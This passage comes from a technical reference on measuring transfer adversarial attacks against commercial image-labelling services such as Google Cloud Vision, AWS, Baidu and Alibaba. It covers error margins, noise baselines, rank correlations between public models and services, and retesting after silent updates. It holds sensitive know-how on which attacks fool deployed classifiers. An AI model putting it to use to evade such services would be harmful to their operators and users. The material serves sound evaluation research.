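A success rate against a service should therefore be reported with the scoring rule, label mapping and threshold used to calculate it. If the tester also saves the full responses, other researchers can rescore them under a different rule without sending more queries.

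### How many images a comparison needs

A rate measured on a small sample can also be wrong by chance. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Zhang and colleagues used 60 images on Baidu. An 80% success rate on 60 images has a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{60}}\approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 images.

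The margin for a difference between two attacks is wider, because both rates are uncertain. The table treats the two attacks in each comparison as if they used separate sets of images:

| Comparison | Images | Difference | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xiao, new attack and earlier attack | 1,000 | 9.6 points | ±3.5 |
| Qin and colleagues, new attack and earlier attack | 500 | 22.0 points | ±6.0 |
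| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted, new attack and earlier attack | 500 | 34.8 points | ±5.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted, earlier attack and PGD | 500 | 1.2 points | ±6.2 |
| *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, new attack and earlier ones | 100 | 7 points | up to ±14 |
| Zhang and colleagues, smallest reported lead | 60 | about 5 points | about ±15, for rates near 80% |

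The three large differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the other three remain in doubt. When both attacks alter the same images, a paired comparison is usually more precise because it uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. A seven-point difference on 100 images could be convincing if the new attack succeeded on every image the old one did and on seven more. A reader can't tell whether the difference is convincing without the counts of disagreements.

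The 5-point lead on Baidu is only three of 60 images, too few to show that the new attack is better, even in a paired comparison. If the attacks disagreed on only those three images, one of two equally good attacks would still win all three a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on six and the new attack won all six, a 10-point lead, that chance would fall to about 3%.

The results in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* show why a paper should state its image count clearly. Average targeted success on Google was 35% for the earlier attack, 57% for the new one and 70% for the new one with several surrogates. The paper describes the test as five labels over 100 images, which could mean 100 images in total or 100 per label. If the total is 100, the 13-point gain from extra surrogates is about as large as its margin of error. If there were 100 per label, the margin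 is about 6 points and the gain clearly exceeds it.

These margins account only for the choice of images and assume that the images are independent. Mao and colleagues sent 36,000 adversarial examples to each service in their object-labelling test, but these came from only 200 photographs in ten classes. A mistake in mapping one class affects a tenth of the photographs and could move a misclassification rate by up to 10 percentage points. Sending more versions of the same photographs would not reduce that error.

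For the holiday-photo service, the tester has 400 photographs and a success rate of 30%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. Suppose rescoring the saved responses gives 24% with a wide mapping and 38% with a narrow one. Changing the mapping then moves the rate by 6 to 8 points, more than the margin from the choice of photographs, so the tester should report all three rates.

The tester can also score the local model with the service's vocabulary, in which a pug and a bulldog may both be "dog", to check how much of the 13-point difference comes from labels. Suppose this lowers the attack's success rate on the local model, with resizing and JPEG, from 43% to 36%. Labels then account for 7 of the 13 points. The other 6 are within the difference's margin of error, about 6.5 points, so they are not firm evidence that the service has any further defence.

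## Comparing attacks across several services

Most published tests on Google or Baidu compare a few attacks on one service, so they cannot separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the service. Mao and colleagues sent the same images to four services. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks on public models and then on Google. Together, the two studies give the best evidence on how well transfer rates on public models predict success against deployed services, although their main figures seem to contradict each other.

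### One set of images, four services

Mao and colleagues tested attacks on two tasks, recognizing objects from ten ImageNet classes and telling men from women in portraits. For each task, they altered each of 200 photographs in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. They sent the object images to Google, AWS, Baidu and Alibaba, and the portraits to all except Google, which did not offer gender classification.

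Most of the 180 settings used a ResNet as the surrogate. The researchers varied its depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), whether it had been pretrained on all of ImageNet, and whether its training data was ordinary, augmented or adversarial. With nine attacks, that makes 162 settings (3 × 2 × 3 × 9), leaving 18 for VGG-16 and Inception-v3. The surrogates learned the ten classes from only about 500 photographs each. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 colour levels. This is enough to leave a faint visible pattern, so Mao and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test.

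Averaged over the ResNet settings, the results for objects were:

| | Google | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 23.2% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| Matching rate | 10.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 9.7% |

These rates show how often an attacker would succeed by picking a setting at random, and some of the settings are very poor. A competent attacker would use only the best settings, so the rates are of little use for predicting that attacker's success.

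The differences between services matter more for prediction. All four services received identical images, so any zoo transfer rate measured on those images would be the same for all of them, but the deployment gap would differ by 16.8 points between Google and Alibaba. A zoo rate therefore cannot accurately predict success against both without further information about the service.

Mao and colleagues rightly warn against reading the table as a ranking of security. The label mappings and thresholds differ between services, and the order changes with the measure. Alibaba had the fewest misclassifications but nearly the highest matching rate, while Baidu had many misclassifications and the lowest matching rate. In the gender task, Baidu misclassified a larger share of the men than Alibaba did (11.7% versus 4.9%) but a smaller share of the women (6.9% versus 8.2%).

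Some of Google's 23.2% may not come from the attacks, because the misclassification rate includes images the service would get wrong unaltered. Google seems to have misclassified nearly a fifth of the images even when attacks made only the smallest change needed to fool the surrogate, and errors it would have made anyway are a likely reason. But Mao and colleagues describe the four services' accuracies on unaltered images as similar, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Google and the other services.

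### Why the service and the attack explain most of the variation

To separate the factors, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the 648 misclassification rates from the ResNet surrogates (162 settings on four services). The model adds up one number for each choice:

$$\hat m = b_{\text{service}} + b_{\text{pretraining}} + b_{\text{data}} + b_{\text{attack}}$$

For an ordinary ResNet without pretraining, the baseline for Google is 23.5 points. FGSM adds 7.3 points, for an estimate of 30.8%. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, subtracts 5.0 points, for an estimate of 18.5%. On Alibaba, the estimates are 14.0% for FGSM and 1.7% for DeepFool.

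$R^2$ is the share of the variation among the 648 rates that the model accounts for. The service alone accounts for 64.5%. Adding pretraining and training data raises this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raises it to 89.9%. Surrogate depth does not measurably increase it. Because every combination of factors occurs equally often, the shares do not depend on the order in which the factors are added.

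Average misclassification differed by 16.8 points between services and by 12.8 points between attacks, but by less than 2 points between surrogates with and without pretraining. An attacker in this experiment gained much more from changing the attack than from changing whether the surrogate was pretrained.

That conclusion depends on what the researchers chose to vary. None of the nine attacks was designed for transfer, and each ran with fixed settings. If the study had included attacks as different as I-FGSM and OPS, the choice of attack would probably have explained a much larger share of the variation. The proportions also change with the task. For women misclassified as men, the choice of service explained only 15% of the variation, and the choice of attack explained 34%.

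Using ten classes is also a limitation. Mao and colleagues report very small p-values for some differences between services, but these do not account for the chance that the services would rank differently on ten other classes.

### Which laboratory rules held

Researchers had already worked out several rules about transfer from experiments on public models. Mao and colleagues checked whether those rules also hold on services:

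| Rule from the laboratory | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones | Held. FGSM beat PGD by 7.0 points |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed. Depth made no consistent difference |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed. No architecture was best throughout |
| A larger logit gap improves transfer | Failed. A gap in probabilities was a better guide |
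| A larger L-infinity norm improves transfer | Held in part. The L2 norm mattered much more |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part. Matching rates were low, but above zero |

A second one-step attack, Step-LLC, also beat its iterated version, by 7.6 points. It takes a single step towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. CW2, which searches for the smallest successful change, did 12 points worse than FGSM. The iterated version of Step-LLC and CW2 probably overfit the surrogate, as in the zoo experiments.

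Mao and colleagues recommend trying FGSM first when testing a service. That was reasonable advice for choosing among these nine attacks, but it holds only for plain iteration and is now outdated. Most newer attacks are iterated but avoid overfitting by other means, such as transforming the picture at each step.

The evidence on surrogate depth is mixed. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers gave nearly the same misclassification rates on objects. In a separate test, images crafted on VGG-16 did about 8 points better than those crafted on VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate can be too simple or too complex, and that an intermediate depth is best. But it seems odd that VGG-13 and VGG-19 performed identically if depth caused the peak at 16 layers. A quirk of the particular VGG-16 network could explain the result equally well.

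The conflict with the laboratory rule is also smaller than it appears in the table. Demontis and colleagues, who proposed the rule, measured a model's complexity by how much its loss varies and how large its gradients are. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters instead, because calculating the variation in the loss required too much computation for large networks. A deeper network need not be more complex by Demontis and colleagues' measure.

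Pretraining improved the surrogates' accuracy by about 5%, lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. If pretraining simply made the surrogate more like the service, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that an untargeted attack depends on where the class boundaries lie, while a targeted one depends on the direction towards the other class, which a more accurate surrogate captures better. In the gender task, pretraining raised both error rates, by 1.9 and 1.3 points.

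The *logit gap* is the difference between a network's raw scores for its wrong answer and for the runner-up. Some attacks let the user require a larger gap, on the theory that an image that fools the surrogate confidently will also fool other models. But raw scores have no fixed scale, and multiplying them all by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing any answer. Mao and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the logit gap and success on the services (p = 0.303), but they found a clear one when they converted the scores to probabilities before measuring the gap (p = 0.002). When they raised the required logit gap from 60 to 200 for one surrogate, fewer images met the requirement, and the success rate on AWS did not improve.

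Images that the surrogate misclassified before the attack also transferred better, and Mao and colleagues suggest using such images as starting points. The service may well misclassify these images without any attack, which is one more reason to use a clean filter when measuring transfer.

### The size of the perturbation

The last rule is about how to measure the size of a change. Unlike the L-infinity norm, the L2 norm grows with every value that changes. Mao and colleagues found that misclassification correlated more strongly with the L2 norm (above 0.8) than with the L-infinity norm (at most 0.41).

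Even the weaker correlation seems to come from the link between the two norms, which had a correlation of 0.51 with each other. Let $X_1$ be the L2 norm, $X_2$ the L-infinity norm and $Y$ the misclassification rate, each divided by its standard deviation. Taking out the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ explains leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y)-\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,Y)$$

With correlations of 0.41, 0.51 and a little over 0.8, the two terms nearly cancel. The remainder was between −0.04 and −0.07 on the four services.

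The L-infinity budget may still matter. Every attack with a budget used all of it, so the L-infinity norm hardly differed between them and could not explain much. A larger budget would also allow a larger L2 norm. The finding helps explain the success of FGSM, which moves almost every value by the full 0.1 and so has nearly the largest L2 norm the budget allows. Part of its lead over PGD may come from the size of the change rather than a better choice of direction.

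### How often noise alone fools a service

Mao and colleagues tested this directly. They changed every value in a picture by plus or minus 0.1, choosing each sign at random, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. No gradient was involved. The table compares the resulting error rates with estimates for FGSM, calculated here from the published regression coefficients:

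| Misclassification rate | Google | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average over ResNet surrogates (estimate) | 30.4% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 13.6% |
| FGSM, pretrained VGG-16 surrogate (estimate) | 45.1% | 29.0% | 42.4% | 30.4% |
| Random patterns | 39.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

On all four services, random patterns beat the average FGSM attack from a ResNet. The estimates for VGG-16 are higher than those for random patterns, but only by 5 to 6 points on Google, Baidu and Alibaba, and by 12.5 on AWS.

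Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that a large L2 norm creates transferability. A simpler reading is that these services often fail on heavily degraded pictures, whatever the cause. Someone who tested Google with only FGSM images would have seen 30% errors and concluded that the attack transferred, even though noise of the same size caused at least as many errors.

The researchers selected the random patterns that fooled the surrogate, so the patterns are not quite pure noise. But this selection does very little to align them with a direction the attacker might want. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 786,000 colour values, and the best of 1,000 random patterns would typically have a correlation of only about 0.004 with any given direction. Selection could still favour photographs that are easy to misclassify, which would raise the rates.

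In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) had already shown that the API was sensitive to noise. They added impulse noise to 100 ImageNet photographs, setting a random share of the colour values to either 0 or 255. They started with 5% of the values and added 5 percentage points at a time until Google returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% on average, and 35% was enough for every photograph. With 40 portraits, Google stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8%.

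The noise was much stronger than in modern transfer tests. Changing 14.25% of the pixel values to black or white gives a root-mean-square change of at least 48 levels, against a maximum of 16 under the usual budget. Hosseini and colleagues also stopped at the first success, so their figures reflect an average of nearly three submissions per photograph. When they filtered the noisy pictures before submitting them, Google returned mostly the original labels. Their 2017 test shows that noise can fool a service, but its figures can't serve as a baseline for a different budget or a current version of the service.

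A claim of transfer therefore needs a *noise baseline*, the service's error rate on the same photographs with non-adversarial noise of the same size. The tester can make this noise by randomly flipping the signs of the values in each adversarial perturbation, which leaves both norms unchanged. This control is weaker for smooth perturbations, because flipping the signs turns them into fine grain that resizing or compression can remove. The tester can also add each perturbation to a different photograph, which preserves the perturbation's texture but separates it from the photograph it was made for.

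Suppose the tester of the holiday-photo service sends noisy versions of the same 400 photographs, and the service misreads 32, or 8%. The attack fooled the service on 120, including 28 of those 32. That leaves 92 photographs, or 23%, on which the attack worked and the noise did not. The service success rate is still 30%, because a real attacker benefits from every error, but only the 23% is good evidence that something learned from the surrogate carried over. The zoo target needs the same noise test before anyone compares it with the service.

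### Newer attacks on public models and on Google

To compare newer attacks fairly, Zhao and colleagues sorted 23 of them into five groups, such as those that transform the input and those that disturb intermediate features, and gave attacks in the same group the same resources. This changed some familiar rankings. VT, which adds random noise to the picture while crafting the attack, beat the older DI, which resizes and pads the picture, by 68.6% to 65.4% when VT used 20 copies of the picture and DI used one. When both used 20 copies, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%.

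The main test used 5,000 photographs that four public convolutional networks all classified correctly, ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate, and a budget of 16/255. For Google, the researchers sent 100 images per attack and counted a success whenever the top label changed. The table shows some of the success rates. The last column gives the typical change per colour value, calculated from the published image-quality scores:

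| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Google | Typical change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 55% | 10.0 |
| AA (imitates another picture's features) | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% | 67% | 11.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 61% | 14.6 |
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 65% | 10.2 |
| FIA (disrupts important features) | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 74% | 12.0 |
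| IAA (adjusts the surrogate for transfer) | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.9% | 50.2% | 79% | 12.1 |
| GAP (trains a generator) | 82.1% | 87.4% | 65.1% | 34.8% | 80% | 14.0 |
| CDA (trains a generator) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 86% | 15.7 |
| GAPF (trains a generator on features) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 94% | 13.7 |

AA scores 17.8 points lower than PGD on DenseNet but 12 points higher on Google. DI beats Admix, a later attack that blends in other pictures, by 12.3 points on DenseNet but trails it by 2 points on Google. The corrected laboratory ranking matches the Google results no better than the old one did.

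Zhao and colleagues also tested ten other defences and found that results depended heavily on which attack was paired with which defence. NRP, a network trained to clean up adversarial images, let through only 3.9% of the CDA images but 78.9% of the PGD images. DiffPure let through 62.0% of the CDA images and 13.1% of the PGD images. The researchers suggest that each defence works best on the kind of perturbation it was trained on, which was fine-grained for DiffPure and broader patterns for NRP. If a service uses an unknown defence like these, an attack's rank against undefended models could be badly misleading.

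One adversarially trained model, called AT, misclassifies 22.2% of the photographs without any attack, and nearly every attack has a success rate between 21.7% and 26.0% against it. The errors on unattacked photographs therefore make AT look less resistant to the attacks than it is, as they also seem to do in the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues.

### How well the zoo ranking predicts the Google ranking

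Zhao and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between the public models and Google, but their results allow one. What follows is this reference's own calculation. It covers 25 rows, PGD and the 23 attacks, one of them in two versions. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an attack's rank on Google and its rank by average success on the four zoo targets. It equals 1 if the two orders agree completely and is near 0 if they are unrelated. Here $n=25$ and the squared differences add up to 1,131.5, so $\rho\approx 0.56$.

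When attack success rates are measured on a single zoo target instead of averaged across targets, their correlation with success rates against Google is 0.41 for DenseNet-121, 0.47 for VGG-19, and 0.59 for both Inception-v3 and ViT. The correlation is weakest for DenseNet and VGG, the two easiest targets to fool, probably because so many attacks succeed nearly every time on them that small differences decide how the attacks rank. A tester choosing an attack for a service should compare candidates on a public model that is hard to fool.

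With a correlation of 0.56, the ranking on public models is useful but often puts particular pairs of attacks in the wrong order. It separates the strongest attacks from the weakest fairly well. CDA and GAPF lead on public models and are among the top three on Google, while PGD is near the bottom on both. The ranking fails almost completely in the middle, where 16 of the 25 rows lie between 59% and 68% on Google although their averages on public models range from 49% to 87%.

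Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. With 100 images, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the ranking of those sixteen attacks on Google is largely unknown. A rough correction for this sampling error raises the correlation only to a little over 0.6.

The generator attacks also complicate the comparison. Four of them rank highest on Google, but they used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, while most other attacks used ResNet-50, and they needed extra data to train the generator. The fifth, TTP, used ResNet-50 and reached only 67%. Excluding all five lowers the correlation with the zoo average to about 0.47.

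The size of the perturbation predicts Google's results almost as well as success rates on the public models do. All the attacks had the same L-infinity budget, but the typical change ranged from 10.0 levels for PGD to 15.7 for CDA. Ranking the attacks by typical change alone gives a correlation of 0.54 with Google, but only 0.32 with the public models. The public-model ranking still helps predict Google's results, since its correlation with them is about 0.49 after controlling for size. But the link with size fits Mao and colleagues' finding that the L2 norm matters on services, and it raises the same doubt about how much of the success is due to noise.

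Zhao and colleagues have no random-noise baseline for Google. Their scoring rule makes one especially important, because a small shift in two confidence scores can change the top label from "dog" to "mammal". Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of PGD's 55% reflects transfer.

### Why the two studies report such different rates

On Google, the lowest success rate that Zhao and colleagues report (55%) is more than twice the average that Mao and colleagues report (23.2%). Better attacks explain part of this gap, but both studies include PGD. The regression predicts a success rate of about 23% on Google for PGD from a ResNet, even with a budget 1.6 times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues used. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than better attacks.

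Different scoring rules are the most obvious cause. Zhao and colleagues count an error whenever the top label changes, while Mao and colleagues count one only if no acceptable label remains above the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues used surrogates trained on all of ImageNet, while Mao and colleagues used ten-class surrogates, half of them trained from scratch on a few thousand photographs. Mao and colleagues also sent larger pictures, 512 pixels a side compared with the 224 that ResNet-50 takes, so Google may have shrunk them more and removed part of the perturbation. One study ran PGD for ten steps and the other for 50, and Google may have changed its model between the two. No published test separates these causes, so neither figure establishes Google's general level of vulnerability.

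### Newer results on Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent

One recent test gives a much higher rank correlation. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) introduces LI-Boost, which makes a perturbation keep working when it shifts by a few pixels. The paper reports four attacks with and without this addition on Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, all crafted on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The zoo column below is an average over the eight public models other than the surrogate, and the service columns are averages over the three services:

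| Attack | Public models | Services, top label wrong | Services, first five labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA (works on intermediate layers) | 25.4% | 49.3% | 21.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 28.2% | 55.4% | 26.7% |
| ILA with LI-Boost | 38.3% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| MI-FGSM with LI-Boost | 41.6% | 63.7% | 35.9% |
| BPA (changes how the surrogate computes gradients) | 67.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| BPA with LI-Boost | 74.5% | 87.6% | 71.9% |
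| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture) | 81.9% | 81.9% | 61.6% |
| BSR with LI-Boost | 90.0% | 87.7% | 71.4% |

The rank correlation between the public models and the services is about 0.90 when a wrong top label counts as success. For individual services, it ranges from 0.86 for Tencent to 0.95 for Alibaba.

The high correlation mostly reflects which attacks are in the list. The list has two weak attacks, two strong ones, and an improved version of each, and success rates on the public models easily separate the weak group from the strong group. Among the two strong attacks and their improved versions, the correlation is zero on both Baidu and Tencent. BSR beats BPA by 14.7 points on the public models but does worse than BPA on both services. New papers usually need to compare strong attacks, and for these the ranking on public models gave no information about the ranking on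 Baidu or Tencent.

The scoring rule affects the attacks' success rates even more than their ranking. For MI-FGSM, the deployment gap is −27.2 points if only the top label must be wrong, and 1.5 points if the top five must all be wrong. For BSR, the gap is zero under the top-label rule and 20.3 points under the top-five rule. Weak attacks do surprisingly well on the services under the top-label rule. The services' errors on clean images could produce that pattern, as could a label mapping that is too narrow.

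In another test, success rates on public models were close to those on the services. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports results for three attacks crafted on a vision transformer. Their success rates were 76% to 86% on Baidu and 74% to 80% on Alibaba, all within 4 points of the same attack's average on public convolutional networks. The test used only photographs that were classified correctly before the attack, which removes one source of error. But it used just 50 photographs, so each service rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the new attack's 2-point lead on Alibaba amounts to one photograph.

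## Testing again after the service changes

A public model such as ResNet-50 is a fixed file, so its zoo transfer rate should come out the same in five years' time. A vendor can replace the model behind a service whenever it likes, so the service success rate and the deployment gap both depend on the date $t$ of the test:

$$D(t) = Z - S(t)$$

If an update lowers the attack's success rate on the holiday-photo service from 30% to 14%, the gap grows from 50 points to 66, even though the images and the zoo target stay the same. An update that the vendor doesn't tell its users about is called a *silent update*.

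### How much commercial services have changed

The largest record of such changes is *HAPI* (2022), by Chen, Jin and colleagues. They sent the same test sets to commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022 and stored about 1.76 million results. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

For image labelling, they tested Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, in October 2020 and February 2022. One test set was COCO, which has about 123,000 photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. Everypixel's accuracy on it fell from 47% to 27%, while Microsoft's rose by about 10 points and Google's by 1. Everypixel was more accurate than Google in 2020 but less accurate in 2022, so a ranking of services can also go out of date.

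These accuracies are not the reverse of the error rates in a transfer test. For each photograph, Chen and colleagues divide the number of labels that the service and the dataset share by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|P_i\cap Y_i|}{|P_i\cup Y_i|}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of labels the service returns and $Y_i$ is the set of true labels. A service that returns only "person" for a person holding a tennis racket scores one half, but a tester whose label mapping accepts "person" would count no error. Chen and colleagues suspect that Everypixel stopped returning correct labels that had low scores. If so, an attack test would record more errors in the affected classes even if the network were no easier to fool than before.

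The services' answers changed more often than their accuracy did. Everypixel gave a different set of labels for over 70% of the COCO photographs, and Microsoft's emotion recognition service changed about 3% of its answers on one set of faces while its accuracy stayed almost the same. An update can fix some mistakes and introduce others, so a steady attack success rate doesn't show that the same adversarial images still work.

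Not every service changes quickly. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that accuracy moved by more than 1 point in 12 of 36 cases between spring 2020 and spring 2021. Only two of those 12 were in the study's one vision task, recognizing emotions in faces. The HAPI team repeated the image-labelling tests in August 2022 and found little change since February.

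### What users can see and choose

Some of these updates were public. According to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, a new label model became the default on December 4, 2020, between the two HAPI tests. If the researchers used the default, this publicly documented update caused at least part of the change they measured in Google's labels. Google announced another label model in August 2024.

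Google Cloud's *Feature* reference page lists two model options for labels, "builtin/stable" (the default) and "builtin/latest". In the August 2024 update, users could try the new model as "latest" for 90 days before it became the default, and could keep the old one as "builtin/legacy" for 90 days after that. During such a period, a tester can send the same images to both models on the same day, which is a cleaner comparison than two tests a year apart.

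However, none of these names identifies a fixed version. In May 2022, Google moved its "stable" text-recognition model to a new version on the 2nd, moved it back on the 5th because of a bug, and upgraded it again by the 20th. Identical requests sent on the 3rd and the 10th would have reached different versions, so a test report needs to give the date as well as the option.

For Amazon's service, AWS documents a response field, `labelModelVersion`, that gives the version of the model that produced the labels, so users can see a version change even if nobody announced it. They may not be able to go back to an earlier version. The request options that AWS lists for an older release of its command-line tool don't include one for choosing a version.

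A version number may also not reflect changes outside the model. For example, Google turned on automatic image rotation in a text-recognition update, then turned it off again in March 2021. A preprocessing change like this could alter an attack's success rate even if the classifier stays the same.

### Detecting a change with few queries

The cheapest check is to save a service's answers to a fixed set of photographs and send the same files again later. If an update changes a share $c$ of all answers, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen photographs miss it is

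$$(1-c)^n$$

Checking 100 photographs leaves a 5% chance of missing an update that changes 3% of answers. Checking three would leave less than a 3% chance of missing one as large as Everypixel's. Checking 100 photographs costs 15 cents at Google's price of $15 per 10,000 images, which HAPI records for both 2020 and 2022.

The tester should first send each photograph twice on the same day, because a service might give different answers even without an update. Faulty records can also look like service changes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which reuses the HAPI data, dropped one speech dataset because some example IDs appeared twice, with conflicting answers from the same provider in the same period.

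Measuring what changed takes more queries. *Did the Model Change?* introduces a method called MASA, which estimates the change in a service's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often pictures of each class receive each label. It needs the old matrix and a labelled test set, and works as follows:

1. Sort the test pictures into groups by true class and by difficulty, which a cheap public model can estimate.
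2. Send two pictures from each group to the service.
3. Choose the next picture from the group that currently adds most to the uncertainty of the estimate, and repeat until the query budget runs out.
4. Combine the groups' results in proportion to their size, and subtract the old matrix.

The ideal number of queries for a group is proportional to $p\,\sigma$, where $p$ is the group's share of the test set and

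$$\sigma^2 = 1-\sum_j q_j^2$$

with $q_j$ the share of the group's pictures that receive label $j$. If a service always recognizes dogs but guesses between two labels for cats, $\sigma^2$ is 0 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. Nearly all the queries should then go to cats.

MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate changes equally accurately. For the change in Microsoft's emotion recognition, it needed about 2,600 queries instead of 19,900. That comparison overstates the savings, since HAPI lists only 6,358 pictures in the dataset, and sending all of them would have given the exact answer.

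MASA assumes one label per picture, so it doesn't fit a service that returns a list of labels. A tester can adapt it by recording only whether the scoring rule counts each response as an error. Photographs on which the attack nearly always works or nearly always fails then need few repeat queries.

### Adversarial images sent at two dates

All of this evidence concerns ordinary inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. An update could change many of a service's answers on clean images without changing an attack's success rate, or the reverse. No one seems to have published a test that sent a large set of adversarial ImageNet photographs to the same labelling service on two different dates.

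In the closest test, which used faces, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (*Face-Off*, 2020) used a surrogate face recognition model to alter photographs of the actor Matt Damon to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio. They sent the altered photographs to Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++, which each return a confidence that two photographs show the same person. In August 2018, one of their two attacks brought this confidence below 50% once the perturbation's L2 norm reached about 6 on Azure, 4.5 on Rekognition and 12 on Face++.

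Two years later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues sent the same images again, and the attack still worked on all three services, to varying degrees. They conclude that the vendors had not deployed defences. The result supports only the weaker claim that any changes the vendors made did not stop these images. The test covered one pair of faces, and without error rates on clean and noisy photographs at both dates, nobody can tell whether the models had changed at all.

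By contrast, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reports that one altered image, the skiing photograph that Google's service labelled as a dog in 2018, no longer fooled it in 2019. The paper's own attack needed about 400 queries in January 2019 with changes limited to 5% of the colour range. In May it needed about 500, even with that limit doubled.

Google Cloud lists no new label model between June 2017 and October 2020, so this may have been a silent update. One image is weak evidence, though, because an attacker who builds an image by querying a service usually stops soon after the image crosses a class boundary. Even a slight change to the model, or to how the file was saved, could then make the attack fail. The conflicting results for Fawkes on Azure may also reflect an update, since BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* mentions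 that Fawkes's developers saw signs in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained against the tool.

A laboratory test shows how much difference a replacement model could make. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, the researchers crafted images on four ImageNet models available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on later public models. The last column, calculated here from the published accuracies, gives the share of correct answers that the attack removed, assuming that pictures a model already got wrong stayed wrong:

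| Model | Year | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 44% | 46% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

The researchers describe the old images as nearly ineffective against later models. That is fair if the right class only has to be among the model's top five answers, where the loss for ViT-16 is about 11%, but a 31% loss on the top answer is still a serious failure. A model's age is also a poor guide by itself. The two 2019 models have the same design and clean accuracy, but their developers trained them differently, and one lost far more correct answers than the other. An update could therefore greatly change the attack success rate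 against a service without changing the service's clean accuracy.

### A worked two-date test

For the holiday-photo service, the tester keeps clean, noisy and adversarial versions of the same 400 photographs. In the first test, the service misreads 32 of the noisy photographs (8%) and 120 of the adversarial ones (30%). It misreads none of the clean ones because of the clean filter. A year later the tester sends the same 1,200 files, which would cost $1.80 at Google's recorded price. Saving the files again as JPEGs or drawing new random noise would add a difference unrelated to the service.

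Here are four possible results. The last column counts photographs that the service gets right when clean and when noisy but wrong when adversarial, as a share of those it gets right when clean:

| Second test | Clean errors | Noisy errors | Adversarial errors | Attack works, noise doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 8% | 30% | 23% |
| Model worse in general | 10% | 17% | 37% | 23% |
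| Model more sensitive to noise | 0% | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| Model resists this attack | 0% | 8% | 14% | 7% |

Only the last row shows a change specific to the attack. In the second row, the service now misreads 40 clean photographs. Among the other 360, the attack still succeeds on 30% and noise on 8%, so the rise from 30% to 37% comes entirely from those 40. In the third row, the attack fools the service on more photographs, but noise of the same size also causes the service to misread the additional ones.

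A small rise in errors on clean photographs may not mean that the service has become less accurate. The tester chose photographs that the old model got right, so a new model that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes will do slightly worse on them. The tester can avoid this bias by also keeping a second set of clean photographs, regardless of whether the old model got them right.

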